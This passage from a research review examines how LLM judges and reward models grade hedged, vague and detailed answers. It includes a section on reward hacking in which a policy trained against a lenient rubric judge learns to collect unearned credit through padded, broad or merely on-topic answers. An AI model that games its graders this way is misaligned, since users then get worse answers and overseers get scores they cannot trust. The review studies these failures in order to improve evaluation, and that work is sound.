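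They rewrote the templates and expanded the benchmark to 320 questions and 5,120 answers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw a reference answer each time. It was now right on 99.8 per cent of both plain and hedged answers, so the penalty disappeared. Seven of its ten remaining mistakes came from one question, where the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

The results changed when the judge compared answers directly. It had to pick the more correct answer or declare a tie, and Datta and Baitalik report the following choices.

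| Pair | Plain wins | Hedged wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| hedged right, plain wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When the plain and hedged answers were both right, the judge almost always chose the plain one. The ideal order allows this, since it puts a plain right answer first, but the judge's task was to compare correctness, and the two answers were equally correct. The judge readily declared ties between wrong answers. Tone almost never outweighed the facts, since a plain wrong answer beat a hedged right one only twice in 1,280 comparisons.

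The pilot used one judge with one prompt to grade short factual answers, and it had no human comparison. The researchers note that a plain answer may win because it looks more like the reference. Even so, the pilot is a good reason to be wary of penalties found in other rewriting experiments. Lee and colleagues checked their hedged sentences by hand and corrected a few, but a sentence that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and then gives one is still odd.

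### Higher scores for hedged image descriptions

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*. They took 96 answers to questions about images, written by the small open model LLaVA-1.5-7B, and edited them with fixed rules, such as changing "there is" to "there appears to be". Three recent judges then scored both versions with the same prompts.

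| Judge | Original score | Edited score | Flagged as hallucinated, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 54 and 51 of 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 60 and 59 of 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 61 and 58 of 96 |

Average scores rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points, or about 8 per cent, and the rise was statistically significant for each judge. The change in flags is much less convincing because it involves only one to three answers.

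The hedges may not have caused the higher scores. The rules also added a stock phrase about "the visual information in the image" to the start of each answer and a filler sentence to the end. In the paper's example, a ten-word answer about an empty bench grew to 34 words, and only four of the 24 extra words were hedging. The filler sentence praised the image's clarity and mentioned "a detailed observation", which sounds more confident than doubtful. The experiment can't show whether scores rose because of the added length, the appearance of careful observation or the hedges.

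Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in VLFeedback, a dataset of answers about images with ratings from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers of similar length, the preferred ones contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The count includes "suggesting" and "indicating", which often introduce an inference without expressing much doubt. Excluding both words and their related forms lowers the ratio only to 1.44.

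The researchers did not hold the content of those answers fixed, so the better answers might also have been the more cautious ones. However, when they relabelled pairs by how well each answer matched the image in the model's internal representations, the preferred answers contained only 1.02 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. If that measure is sound, answers that fit the image better don't naturally contain many more hedges, and the excess came from GPT-4V's preference for hedged answers.

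Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the GPT-4V preferences made it hedge more. The team used direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Across three benchmarks, the trained model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before. The share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 79 to 98 per cent on one benchmark, from 77 to 100 per cent on another and from 11 to 55 per cent on the third. The 2.3-fold increase is in the raw number of hedges, so longer answers could account for part of it.

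The same training also made the descriptions more accurate. On one of those benchmarks, the share of descriptions that mentioned at least one object not in the image fell from 53 to 44 per cent. Adding "appears to be" wouldn't remove an invented object, so the model must have learned something useful from the preferences along with the hedging.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

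| Study | Grader | Reference answer | Grading | Effect of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | one reward model | no | single | large penalty, on openings alone |
| Lee and colleagues | five judges | yes | single | right answers lose 1 to 47 points |
| Lee and colleagues | five judges | no | pairs | right answers lose 5 to 30 points |
| Fein and colleagues | five reward models | no | single scores, then ranked | right answers lose 9 to 31 points |
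| Datta and Baitalik | one judge | yes | single | none |
| Datta and Baitalik | one judge | yes | pairs | plain wins if both are right |
| Liang and colleagues | three judges | not stated | single | scores rise by 0.17 to 0.20 |

Giving a judge a reference answer seems to stop it from favouring a confident tone over correct facts. GPT-4o-mini almost never preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged right one when it had a reference answer. Among judges without a reference, GPT-4o did so in 12 per cent of pairs and the five reward models in 47 to 72 per cent. The questions and graders were different, but the pattern makes sense because a judge that can check a claim has less reason to rely on how confident it sounds.

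But a reference doesn't always remove the penalty. GPT-4o had a reference answer when it rejected so many of GPT-4's correct but hedged answers. References also can't explain why the image descriptions gained from hedging. Liang and colleagues don't say whether their judges saw reference answers, but graders elsewhere penalised hedging with and without them.

Comparing answers in pairs clearly matters when they differ only in hedging. GPT-4o-mini accepted plain and hedged versions equally often when it graded them one at a time, but almost always chose the plain one when it saw both. When one answer is wrong, the judge has a better basis for choosing, and pairing seems less harmful. GPT-4o's accuracy on EMBER's pairs fell by 5 points, less than it fell on single answers, although the two tasks weren't the same. Pairing can't explain the image result, because those judges scored one answer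 at a time.

The wording of the hedges may explain more of the disagreement. "There appears to be" is mild and common in descriptions of pictures. "I think" and "probably" caused no loss with GPT-4o-mini in single grading, while EMBER's much stronger phrases caused a loss of up to 19 points with GPT-4o. The reward models fit this pattern less well, because they heavily penalised the fairly mild "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A proper test would give the same judge hedges of different strengths, without filler, on answers known to be right or wrong, which none of these studies did.

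The three judges of image descriptions are also newer than the judges in the other experiments, and newer models may have learned to score cautious answers higher. The GPT-4V ratings are some evidence against this explanation, since an older model seems to have favoured hedges on the same kind of task.

### Whether a hedge makes a wrong claim less wrong

The higher scores for hedged image descriptions may not be a mistake. The judges had flagged 56 to 64 per cent of those answers as hallucinated before the edits, and the ideal order allows a wrong answer to gain from a hedge. If the whole rise came from the flagged answers, each gained about 0.3 points on average, and Fein and colleagues would not object to the scoring. If right answers gained just as much, the judges were rewarding style. Liang and colleagues report only overall averages, which fit both explanations.

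They treat any rise as a bias because the claims stayed the same. For a judge that checks facts, that is the correct standard.

Readers, however, rely on plain claims far more than hedged ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capitals, along with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on the reply 86 per cent of the time when the opening was plain and about 10 per cent when it was hedged. In later rounds, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking it up. Applying that scoring to the reliance figures gives an average value for each kind of answer.

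| Answer | Share of people who rely on it | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| right, plain | 86% | 0.86 |
| right, hedged | 10% | 0.10 |
| wrong, hedged | 10% | −0.10 |
| wrong, plain | 86% | −0.86 |

Fein and colleagues propose the same order. The participants were few, all lived in the United States and saw only the openings, so the exact values shouldn't carry much weight. But on this view, giving a hedged wrong description a slightly higher score is defensible, while the reward models' preference for unhedged wrong answers is clearly harmful.

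A hedge is useful to readers only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, when hedges appeared only on wrong answers and participants got feedback, the participants eventually relied on 99 per cent of the confident answers and about 1 per cent of the hedged ones. If a model hedges everything, readers can't use hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones. After training on GPT-4V's preferences, LLaVA-1.5-7B put at least one hedge in nearly every answer on two of the three benchmarks. An image description makes many claims, so the hedges could still help readers if they were mainly on the invented objects, but the counts don't show which claims were hedged.

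## Experiments with vague answers

Researchers can test hedging by editing a few words, but making an answer vague changes what it claims. A fair test of vagueness therefore has to change the claim while holding constant the length, layout and anything else that might sway a grader.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made the most direct attempt to test how AI judges score vague answers. They define vagueness as making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. In their example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague answer says it helps with weight, body composition, health and well-being.

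### Vague and specific versions of the same answer

The experiment used 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing. People wrote 78 of them, and the team generated the other 22. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer as a broad overview, and then rewrote the overview to make it concrete again. The graders compared the two rewrites, so neither version had the advantage of being an untouched original.

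Four reward models and three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the versions. The reward models were all trained on Skywork, an open preference dataset. Because the questions often needed specialist knowledge, three of the authors provided the human verdicts, which were decided by majority vote. Ninety-eight pairs produced a clear majority, and the reported agreement rate implies that 56 of those votes were unanimous and 42 were two to one.

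The study reports two measures. Let $v_i$ be 1 if a grader chooses the vague version of pair $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $u_i$ be the same for the human majority. Then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |v_i - u_i|$$

In paired comparisons, skew is the judge's rate of choosing the vague version (the earlier $g$), and $h$ is people's rate. Suppose people choose the vague version in 15 of 100 pairs and a judge chooses it in 60, including 10 of those 15. The skew is 60 per cent, and the bias, $g - h$, is 45 percentage points. The judge and the people disagree on 55 pairs, so the miscalibration is 55 per cent.

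The reward models chose the vague version about 61 per cent of the time, and their miscalibration was above 50 per cent. Choosing at random would give a miscalibration of 50 per cent, so on these pairs a coin would have matched the human verdicts slightly better. The same reward models disagreed with people on only about 15 per cent of pairs that tested list formatting, so they weren't simply poor at predicting human choices. The three judges also chose vague answers more often than people did, and vagueness and length were the features on which they differed most from people. (Retraining the reward models on counterexamples later reduced their preference for vagueness.)

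With about 100 pairs, a rate of 61 per cent is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. The people who gave the human verdicts also knew what the study was about.

A bigger problem is that the rewrites changed more than vagueness. The instructions for the vague version were to write an overview that "sounds comprehensive" and touches on a wider range of topics, while those for the specific version were to go deeper on the single most relevant topic. The graders were therefore choosing between a broad, shallow answer and a narrow, deep one. In the paper's main example, the vague answer also has eight labelled headings, while the specific one is in ordinary paragraphs. Reward models in the same study preferred the more structured version of an answer 89.5 per cent of the time, so layout may have helped some of the vague answers win.

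### Whether vagueness wins because it is hard to refute

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people who label preference data may penalize vague statements less because they are harder to show false. If labelers reject answers when they spot errors, they would spot fewer in vague answers and reject them less often than they should. A reward model trained on their choices would then learn to score vague answers too highly.

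The researchers didn't test this explanation, and their analysis of 2,500 training pairs gives it little support. The labellers chose the list 65.5 per cent of the time when only one of the two answers was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one had it. The paper identifies these two features, but not vagueness, as ones the labellers favoured. It also finds that human preferences had about the same relationship to vagueness in the training data as in the experiment, where people chose vague answers much less often than the models did. The labellers may still have been too easy on vague answers, but they don't seem to have preferred them.

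Thakur and colleagues provide better evidence for the idea. They found that GPT-4 Turbo passed 66 per cent of underspecified answers but fewer than 2 per cent of wrong names. A wrong name contradicts the reference answer, whereas an underspecified answer such as "December" doesn't contradict "December 20".

A direct test would compare the same vague answer with an entirely correct specific answer, one with an obvious error, and one with a subtle error. If vague answers win only against errors the judge can find, the judge is correctly penalizing errors. If they also beat correct answers, being hard to refute isn't enough to explain the judge's preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't report whether their specific answers were true. GPT-4o had to supply new details when it made the overviews concrete, and it may have invented some of them.

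### The opposite finding

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) found in *OffsetBias* that judges give too much credence to answers with specifics such as numbers, technical terms and cited authorities. They call this concreteness bias. They collected cases in which judges had chosen the worse answer, guessed which features of those answers had led to the errors, and kept the guesses that held up on further examples.

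The test of concreteness is small, with only 14 pairs of answers, each shown in both orders. In each pair, the wrong answer contains the more impressive detail. PandaLM, a model trained for judging, chose correctly in 4 of the 28 comparisons, GPT-3.5 in 17 and GPT-4o in 26. Two of the four existing reward models chose correctly in all 28. Stronger judges therefore mostly were not misled by false detail on this test.

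GPT-4o did worse when the honest answer offered nothing specific. In another set of 13 pairs, each request was incomplete, such as one for a summary that didn't include the text. The good answer asked for the missing text or admitted uncertainty, and the bad one invented content. GPT-4o chose the good answer only half the time. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, chose it once in 26 comparisons.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, ran a larger test with 362 pairs of answers that people had already ranked. They had a model rewrite both answers in each pair, removing concrete detail from the better one and adding it to the worse one. The share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong was 1.4 per cent for Kimi K2, 1.7 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 75.1 per cent for Auto-J, an older model trained for judging. For the seven reward models, it ranged from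 7.8 to 38.2 per cent.

The low figures may be slightly too low. To make sure that the rewriting hadn't changed which answer was better, the team discarded pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking no longer matched the human one. In some of those pairs, the added detail may have fooled Gemini, and might have fooled other strong judges too.

*BiasScope* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open judge, similarly favours specific, actionable advice over general or cautious guidance, even when caution would be wiser. Gu and colleagues warn that a judge that rewards details without checking them encourages models to make things up rather than be vague.

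### Breadth and detail

Both findings can be true because the experiments changed different things. Park's and Zhou's teams added detail to the worse answer, while the vague answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study were broader as well as less detailed. The table separates detail from breadth, using answers to the exercise question.

| | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | "It lowers blood pressure by making arteries more flexible." | "It is good for the heart." |
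| Broad | "It lowers blood pressure, improves the response to insulin and slows bone loss." | "It supports the heart, metabolism, bones, mood and general well-being." |

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the bottom-right cell with the top-left one. A judge that rewards any sign of thoroughness might prefer the broad, vague answer in that comparison because it covers more, and might prefer a false statistic to a plain true statement because it looks better researched. Such a judge should give low marks to "It is good for the heart", which has neither breadth nor detail. None of these experiments compared answers within each row, which would show whether judges favor vagueness itself.

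One result from the same study fits this explanation. The reward models chose jargon-heavy versions 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for people. Park and colleagues' definition treats technical terms as one of the main signs of concreteness, yet the reward models overvalued them as well as vague overviews, both of which can make an answer sound expert.

The reward models' training may be another explanation. Skywork's data includes OffsetBias, a dataset Park and colleagues built to counter such biases by marking flawed but polished answers as worse. They acknowledge that such a dataset "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction", so it might have trained the four reward models to penalize detail. Nobody has tested this, and it would not readily explain why the three commercial judges also chose vague answers more often than people did.

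### Judges that look for vagueness

If judges overvalue vague answers because they fail to notice the vagueness, telling them to look for it should help. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested how well judges detect ten kinds of covert influence, including "strategic vagueness". This category covers ambiguous wording, phrases such as "some experts believe" and excessive hedging, so it groups vague, evasive and heavily hedged answers together.

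The researchers set up two small open models to answer evasively on one subject, either AI or exercise, and normally on everything else. This produced about 400 answers with known labels, half of them evasive. Three people checked 40 of the answers, and their majority verdict matched the label every time. Their individual verdicts agreed only moderately, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the second-lowest score among the ten categories.

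Each judge checked the answers for strategic vagueness, using a prompt that described it, and for hidden manipulation in general, using a second prompt. The table shows the share of evasive answers each judge caught and the share of normal answers it wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Caught, specific prompt | Wrongly flagged | Caught, general prompt | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 0.5% | 4% | 1.5% |
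| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| o3 | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 1.5% | 59% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 88% | 0.5% | 88% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 90% | 99% | 96% |

Most judges could recognise these answers when the prompt told them what to look for. With the general prompt, the OpenAI models missed nearly all of them. Gemma flagged almost everything under either prompt. The newer GPT-5.4 caught fewer than GPT-4.1. With a third prompt that described all ten categories at once, GPT-4.1 caught 59 per cent, o3 25 per cent and GPT-5.4 3 per cent. A direct question about vagueness may therefore work better than a long list of faults.

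These figures don't show how a judge would grade the answers. A judge could rate an answer as uselessly vague without classifying it as manipulative, so GPT-4.1 would not necessarily give good marks to the 96 per cent that it missed. More worryingly, Srivastav and colleagues found that one judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, often used its reasoning to dismiss manipulative answers as harmless. They observed this across the ten categories in general, and it closely resembles giving an answer the benefit of the doubt.

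Detection also becomes less useful when vague answers are rare. If a share $\pi$ of answers is vague, and a judge catches a share $t$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the proportion of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The next table applies this to GPT-4.1 with the specific prompt and Claude Opus 4 with the general one.

| Share of answers that are vague | GPT-4.1's flags that are correct | Claude Opus 4's flags that are correct |
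|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 75% |
| 5% | 89% | 14% |
| 1% | 61% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 0.3% |

GPT-4.1's results at the bottom of the table are fragile because its false-alarm rate comes from a single mistake in about 200 normal answers. A second mistake would have lowered the 61 per cent figure to about 44 per cent.

When a deployed model is seldom vague, auditing it for vagueness is a serious problem because most of the flagged answers may be clear. The problem is probably less serious once training has made a model vague, since more of the flags will then be correct. But a developer who wants to stop the habit early has to act while vague answers are still rare, and penalising wrongly flagged answers would discourage clear ones.

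### Scores that count only errors

A grader can reward vague answers without being biased towards them. Many measures of factual accuracy divide an answer into separate claims and report the share that are true. They measure precision, penalising false claims but not missing information, so an answer that says only "Exercise affects the body" scores 100 per cent.

Suppose a model could make ten claims about a topic. Six each have a 99 per cent chance of being true, and the other four each have a 60 per cent chance. If the model makes all ten, its expected score is 83 per cent. If it leaves out the four uncertain claims, the score rises to 99 per cent, even though the reader loses two or three true facts on average. Adding ten trivially true statements to the original ten claims would also raise the score, from 83 to 92 per cent, without removing any errors.

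Some benchmarks instead fail an answer if any claim is unsupported, as in the earlier biography example. Padding no longer helps under this rule, but leaving out the four uncertain claims raises the model's chance of passing from 12 to 94 per cent if the errors are independent.

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, uses this stricter rule. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document and a request, and an answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) recognised that a model could score well by evading the request. In one of their examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The document supports the reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", but the reply gives no reasons.

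Jacovi and colleagues therefore added an eligibility check. Three judges decide whether each answer adequately addresses the request, and an answer that all three reject counts as inaccurate. They report that this lowered scores by 1 to 5 per cent. In their table of average scores, the nine models lost 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8 to 82.9 and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6 to 83.6.

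The judges missed most inadequate answers in a separate test, so the small drop doesn't mean that few answers were inadequate. On 450 answers with human labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 63 per cent of the inadequate ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74 per cent and GPT-4o 81 per cent. The paper doesn't say which label counts as positive, but the opposite reading would have the judges rejecting most good answers, which doesn't fit such a small drop. The panel disqualifies an answer only if all three judges reject it, so it can't have caught more than 19 per cent of the inadequate answers, the share GPT-4o caught. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove only the worst answers.

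The judges did even worse at catching inadequate answers when they could also see the document, with Claude passing 74 per cent of them, GPT-4o 89 per cent and Gemini 92 per cent. Perhaps seeing that the document supported a statement made it look like a satisfactory answer. The inadequate answers in the test may not all have been vague, but all the examples printed in the paper are.

A newer benchmark for questions about images, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), instead counts an answer as accurate only if it covers a list of essential facts and contradicts nothing. This rule has a much larger effect on scores.

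| Model | No contradictions | Covers essential facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 58.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

GPT-5 mini scores best of the fifteen models if only contradictions count, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores best if answers must also cover the essential facts. Some of the answers that lost credit were probably specific but incomplete. Still, the list of essential facts seems to make a judge's task easier. Cheng and colleagues compared the automated coverage check with human verdicts and found that the check passed about 17 per cent of the answers that people considered inadequate, far fewer than the eligibility judges did. The tasks and judges were different, so the list may not explain the whole difference.

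Scoring a model only on the questions it attempts creates a similar incentive to abstain. In another part of the same benchmark, GPT-5 mini declined 68 per cent of factual questions and was right on 50 per cent of those it attempted. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 14 per cent and was right on 36 per cent of its attempts. GPT-5 mini scores higher on that measure, although Claude answered almost twice as many questions correctly overall.

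### A matched test

A more conclusive experiment would have the same judge score every kind of answer to the same questions. The Westphalia question would need eight different answers. The last column of the table shows how far the studies described so far have tested each kind.

| Version | Example | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Committed, right or wrong | "1648", "1659" | most studies of judges |
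| Hedged, right or wrong | "probably 1648", "probably 1659" | Lee and colleagues, Fein and colleagues, Datta and Baitalik |
| Vague and true | "in the seventeenth century" | Thakur and colleagues, without matched versions; Bharadwaj and colleagues, without checking truth |
| Vague and false | "in the sixteenth century" | none |
| Evasive | "historians discuss several dates" | Srivastav and colleagues, for detection but not grading |
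| Abstaining | "I don't know" | Park and colleagues, with invented content as the alternative |

Several careful people would grade the same answers under the same instructions. They would have a "maybe" option and an agreed rule for how much credit to give an answer that names only the century. All versions of an answer should read naturally and have similar lengths and layouts, and some vague versions should share no words with the reference answer. For questions that need long answers, the experiment should also vary breadth and detail separately.

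Let $g_v$ be the share of answers of version $v$ that the judge credits and $h_v$ the share that the careful graders credit. The main statistic would be

$$D = (g_{\text{unclear}} - h_{\text{unclear}}) - (g_{\text{wrong}} - h_{\text{wrong}})$$

where "unclear" refers to the vague or evasive versions and "wrong" to the committed wrong one. The second bracket removes the judge's general leniency. If a judge's bias on vague answers is 30 points, and it credits 10 per cent of plainly wrong answers while the careful graders credit none, $D$ is 20 points. Vague and evasive answers should have separate results, because a judge might reward one and not the other.

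The same data would show when a model gains by being vague. Allowing for the judge's errors on specific answers, a model that is sure of the century does better by naming only the century whenever its chance of getting the year right is below

$$p^* = \frac{g_{\text{vague}} - g_{\text{wrong}}}{g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Thakur and colleagues' figures put GPT-4 Turbo's threshold at roughly 68 per cent, compared with zero under the rule their human graders followed. This estimate combines results from different sets of answers, and it is unclear whether the judge was given the same rule as the humans. Using matched versions of each answer and giving the judge and the humans identical instructions would remove both problems.

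To make the test adversarial, the researchers could write several vague and evasive versions of each answer and find the wording that each judge scores highest. Training would tend to find such wordings, so an average over all the versions would probably understate the risk. The researchers should choose the wording using one set of questions and measure $D$ on another, or they will mistake lucky scores for real weaknesses. They should also calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, since eight answers to one question aren't independent. If $D$ has a standard deviation of 0.7 across questions, they could measure it to within about seven points with 400 questions.

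Much of the material already exists. Each of Datta and Baitalik's 320 questions has a reference answer, along with right and wrong answers in both plain and hedged form. Extending this set would require four more versions of each answer and human grades, which their experiment lacked.

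## What models learn when trained against a lenient judge

The judge scores thousands of answers, and training adjusts the model after each batch. If the judge gives credit to bad answers, the model may learn to write more of them. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without the improvement it was supposed to measure.

### How scores change a model

Most of the experiments in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. The policy writes a group of answers, often eight, and the judge scores each one. Answer $i$ then gets an advantage of

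$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a policy answers the Westphalia question eight times, saying "1648" once, "in the seventeenth century" twice and a wrong year five times. If the judge credits both the correct answer and the vague ones, each of those three gets an advantage of 1.29, and each wrong year gets −0.77. Training then reinforces each vague answer as strongly as the correct one, and two of the three credited answers are vague.

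When scores are simply pass or fail and the judge passes a share $q$ of the group, a passed answer gets $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a failed one gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. A pass is worth 2.65 if only one answer in eight passes, but 0.38 if seven do. In the second case the single failed answer gets −2.65, so training under a very lenient judge mostly teaches the policy to avoid whatever the judge still rejects. A vague answer gives it little to reject. (If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.)

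Vague answers become more common when the judge credits them at a higher rate than the group's average. That average mixes the rates for vague and committed answers, so this condition is the same as the earlier one, $g > p$.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same policy against judges of different quality. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the tasks were open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric, and the judge decided whether the answer met each criterion. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met,

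$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $m_k$ is 1 if the judge says the answer meets it and 0 if not.

The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that costs much more to run. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not affect training. Any gap between a judge's reward and the panel's grade therefore comes from how they applied the rubric.

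The main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and asked what share of them the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the credit for criterion $k$ is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the policy gains credit on ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40 per cent. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count, which makes the measure conservative.

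| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrongly credited, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Wrongly credited, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Wrongly rejected, medicine | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Wrongly rejected, science | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
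| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The percentages for agreement and the two kinds of error add up to 100, so the errors are shares of all verdicts. The false-positive rates are higher because they are shares of unmet criteria only. The untrained policy met only about 30 per cent of the medical criteria, which would put the weak judge's false-positive rate in medicine at around 15 per cent.

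The exploitation rate's starting level of 39 per cent is hard to interpret. The weak judge had wrongly credited only 10 per cent of criteria, but the exploitation rate covers only verdicts that have just changed, and borderline verdicts probably change more often than secure ones.

The rise is more informative, though it has two possible causes. The policy may have found more of the judge's mistakes, or it may have stopped making real improvements, which would leave mistakes as a larger share of the new credit. Probably both happened. In medicine, the panel's reward climbed from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues also report that training produced more wrong credits of the same kinds. By the end, about two-thirds of the medical credit the policy was newly earning was credit that no panel member would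 have given.

Larger policies had the same problem. When trained on medicine with the weak judge, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside test that scores medical answers against rubrics written by doctors, with GPT-4.1 as the grader here. The policy trained against the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper says this lost a quarter of the gain, but the figure calculated from its scores is 19 per cent. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

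The panel also consists of language models. The researchers checked its members against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, scoring agreement out of 100 with equal weight for passes and fails. Panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 and the strong judge 80.1 to 80.2, so the panel was hardly closer to the experts than the strong judge. Some of the 15 to 28 per cent exploitation under the strong judge may therefore be panel error. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so the contrast between the two judges is more reliable. However, each combination of judge and subject had only one training run.

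The researchers also found a warning sign that didn't require the panel. They had the policy write answers with access to the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. Under the weak judge, this likelihood stopped improving at about the time the panel's reward peaked, even though the training reward showed no sign of a problem.

### Which errors gave the benefit of the doubt

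A judge can give wrong credit without charitably reading something unclear. To sort 53,447 wrong credits, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each error in a sentence and a smaller model classify the descriptions. The examples in this table are made up, and the last column applies the definition used here, not the paper's.

| Error | Share | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | the criterion asks for the year and the war that ended, and the answer gives only the year | partial credit |
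| Incomplete list | 3.1% | it asks for three signatories, and the answer names two | partial credit |
| Missing support | 16.6% | it asks why Sweden signed, and the answer says only that it did | partial credit |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | it asks for 1648, and the answer says only that the peace ended the Thirty Years' War | benefit of the doubt |
| Topical match | 21.1% | it asks for 1648, and the answer makes general remarks about the negotiations | benefit of the doubt |
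| Concept substitution | 8.3% | it asks about the October treaties, and the answer describes the separate Spanish–Dutch peace | neither |

In the partial-credit cases, the answer meets part of the criterion and the judge gives it full credit. That is lenient, but the answer may be perfectly clear. In the inferred-content cases, the judge credits a claim that the answer never made. In the topical-match cases, it credits an answer for being on the right subject, even though the answer doesn't say what the criterion requires. The last two kinds of error are benefit of the doubt in the proper sense, and together they make up 39 per cent of the wrong credits.

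That share hardly changed during training and was similar for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. The policy earned more credit through charitable readings as training went on, but it also earned more through every other kind of error. Training doesn't seem to have taught the policy to exploit the judge's charity more than its other weaknesses.

### Longer answers and broader coverage

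The classification describes the judge's mistakes and doesn't measure how vague the answers were. Answers became 4.1 times as long in medicine and 2.4 times as long in science under the weak judge, and 2.8 and 1.6 times as long under the strong one. They also contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

Much of this came from the rubrics. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and under 9 per cent rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. A policy can do well on such a rubric by mentioning everything that might be on it.

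In the medical run with the strong judge, three frontier models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions when they were shown the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they were not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

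This resembles the broad overviews that reward models favoured over narrow, detailed answers in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. A broad answer touches on many criteria, and a judge that accepts topical matches will credit some of them even if the answer gives no particulars. But the results for individual kinds of criteria don't suggest that the policy was dropping particulars as it learned to say more. The share of required topics it mentioned rose from 35 to 58 per cent, and the share of required specific assertions it made rose from 21 to 34 per cent, a similar gain in proportion.

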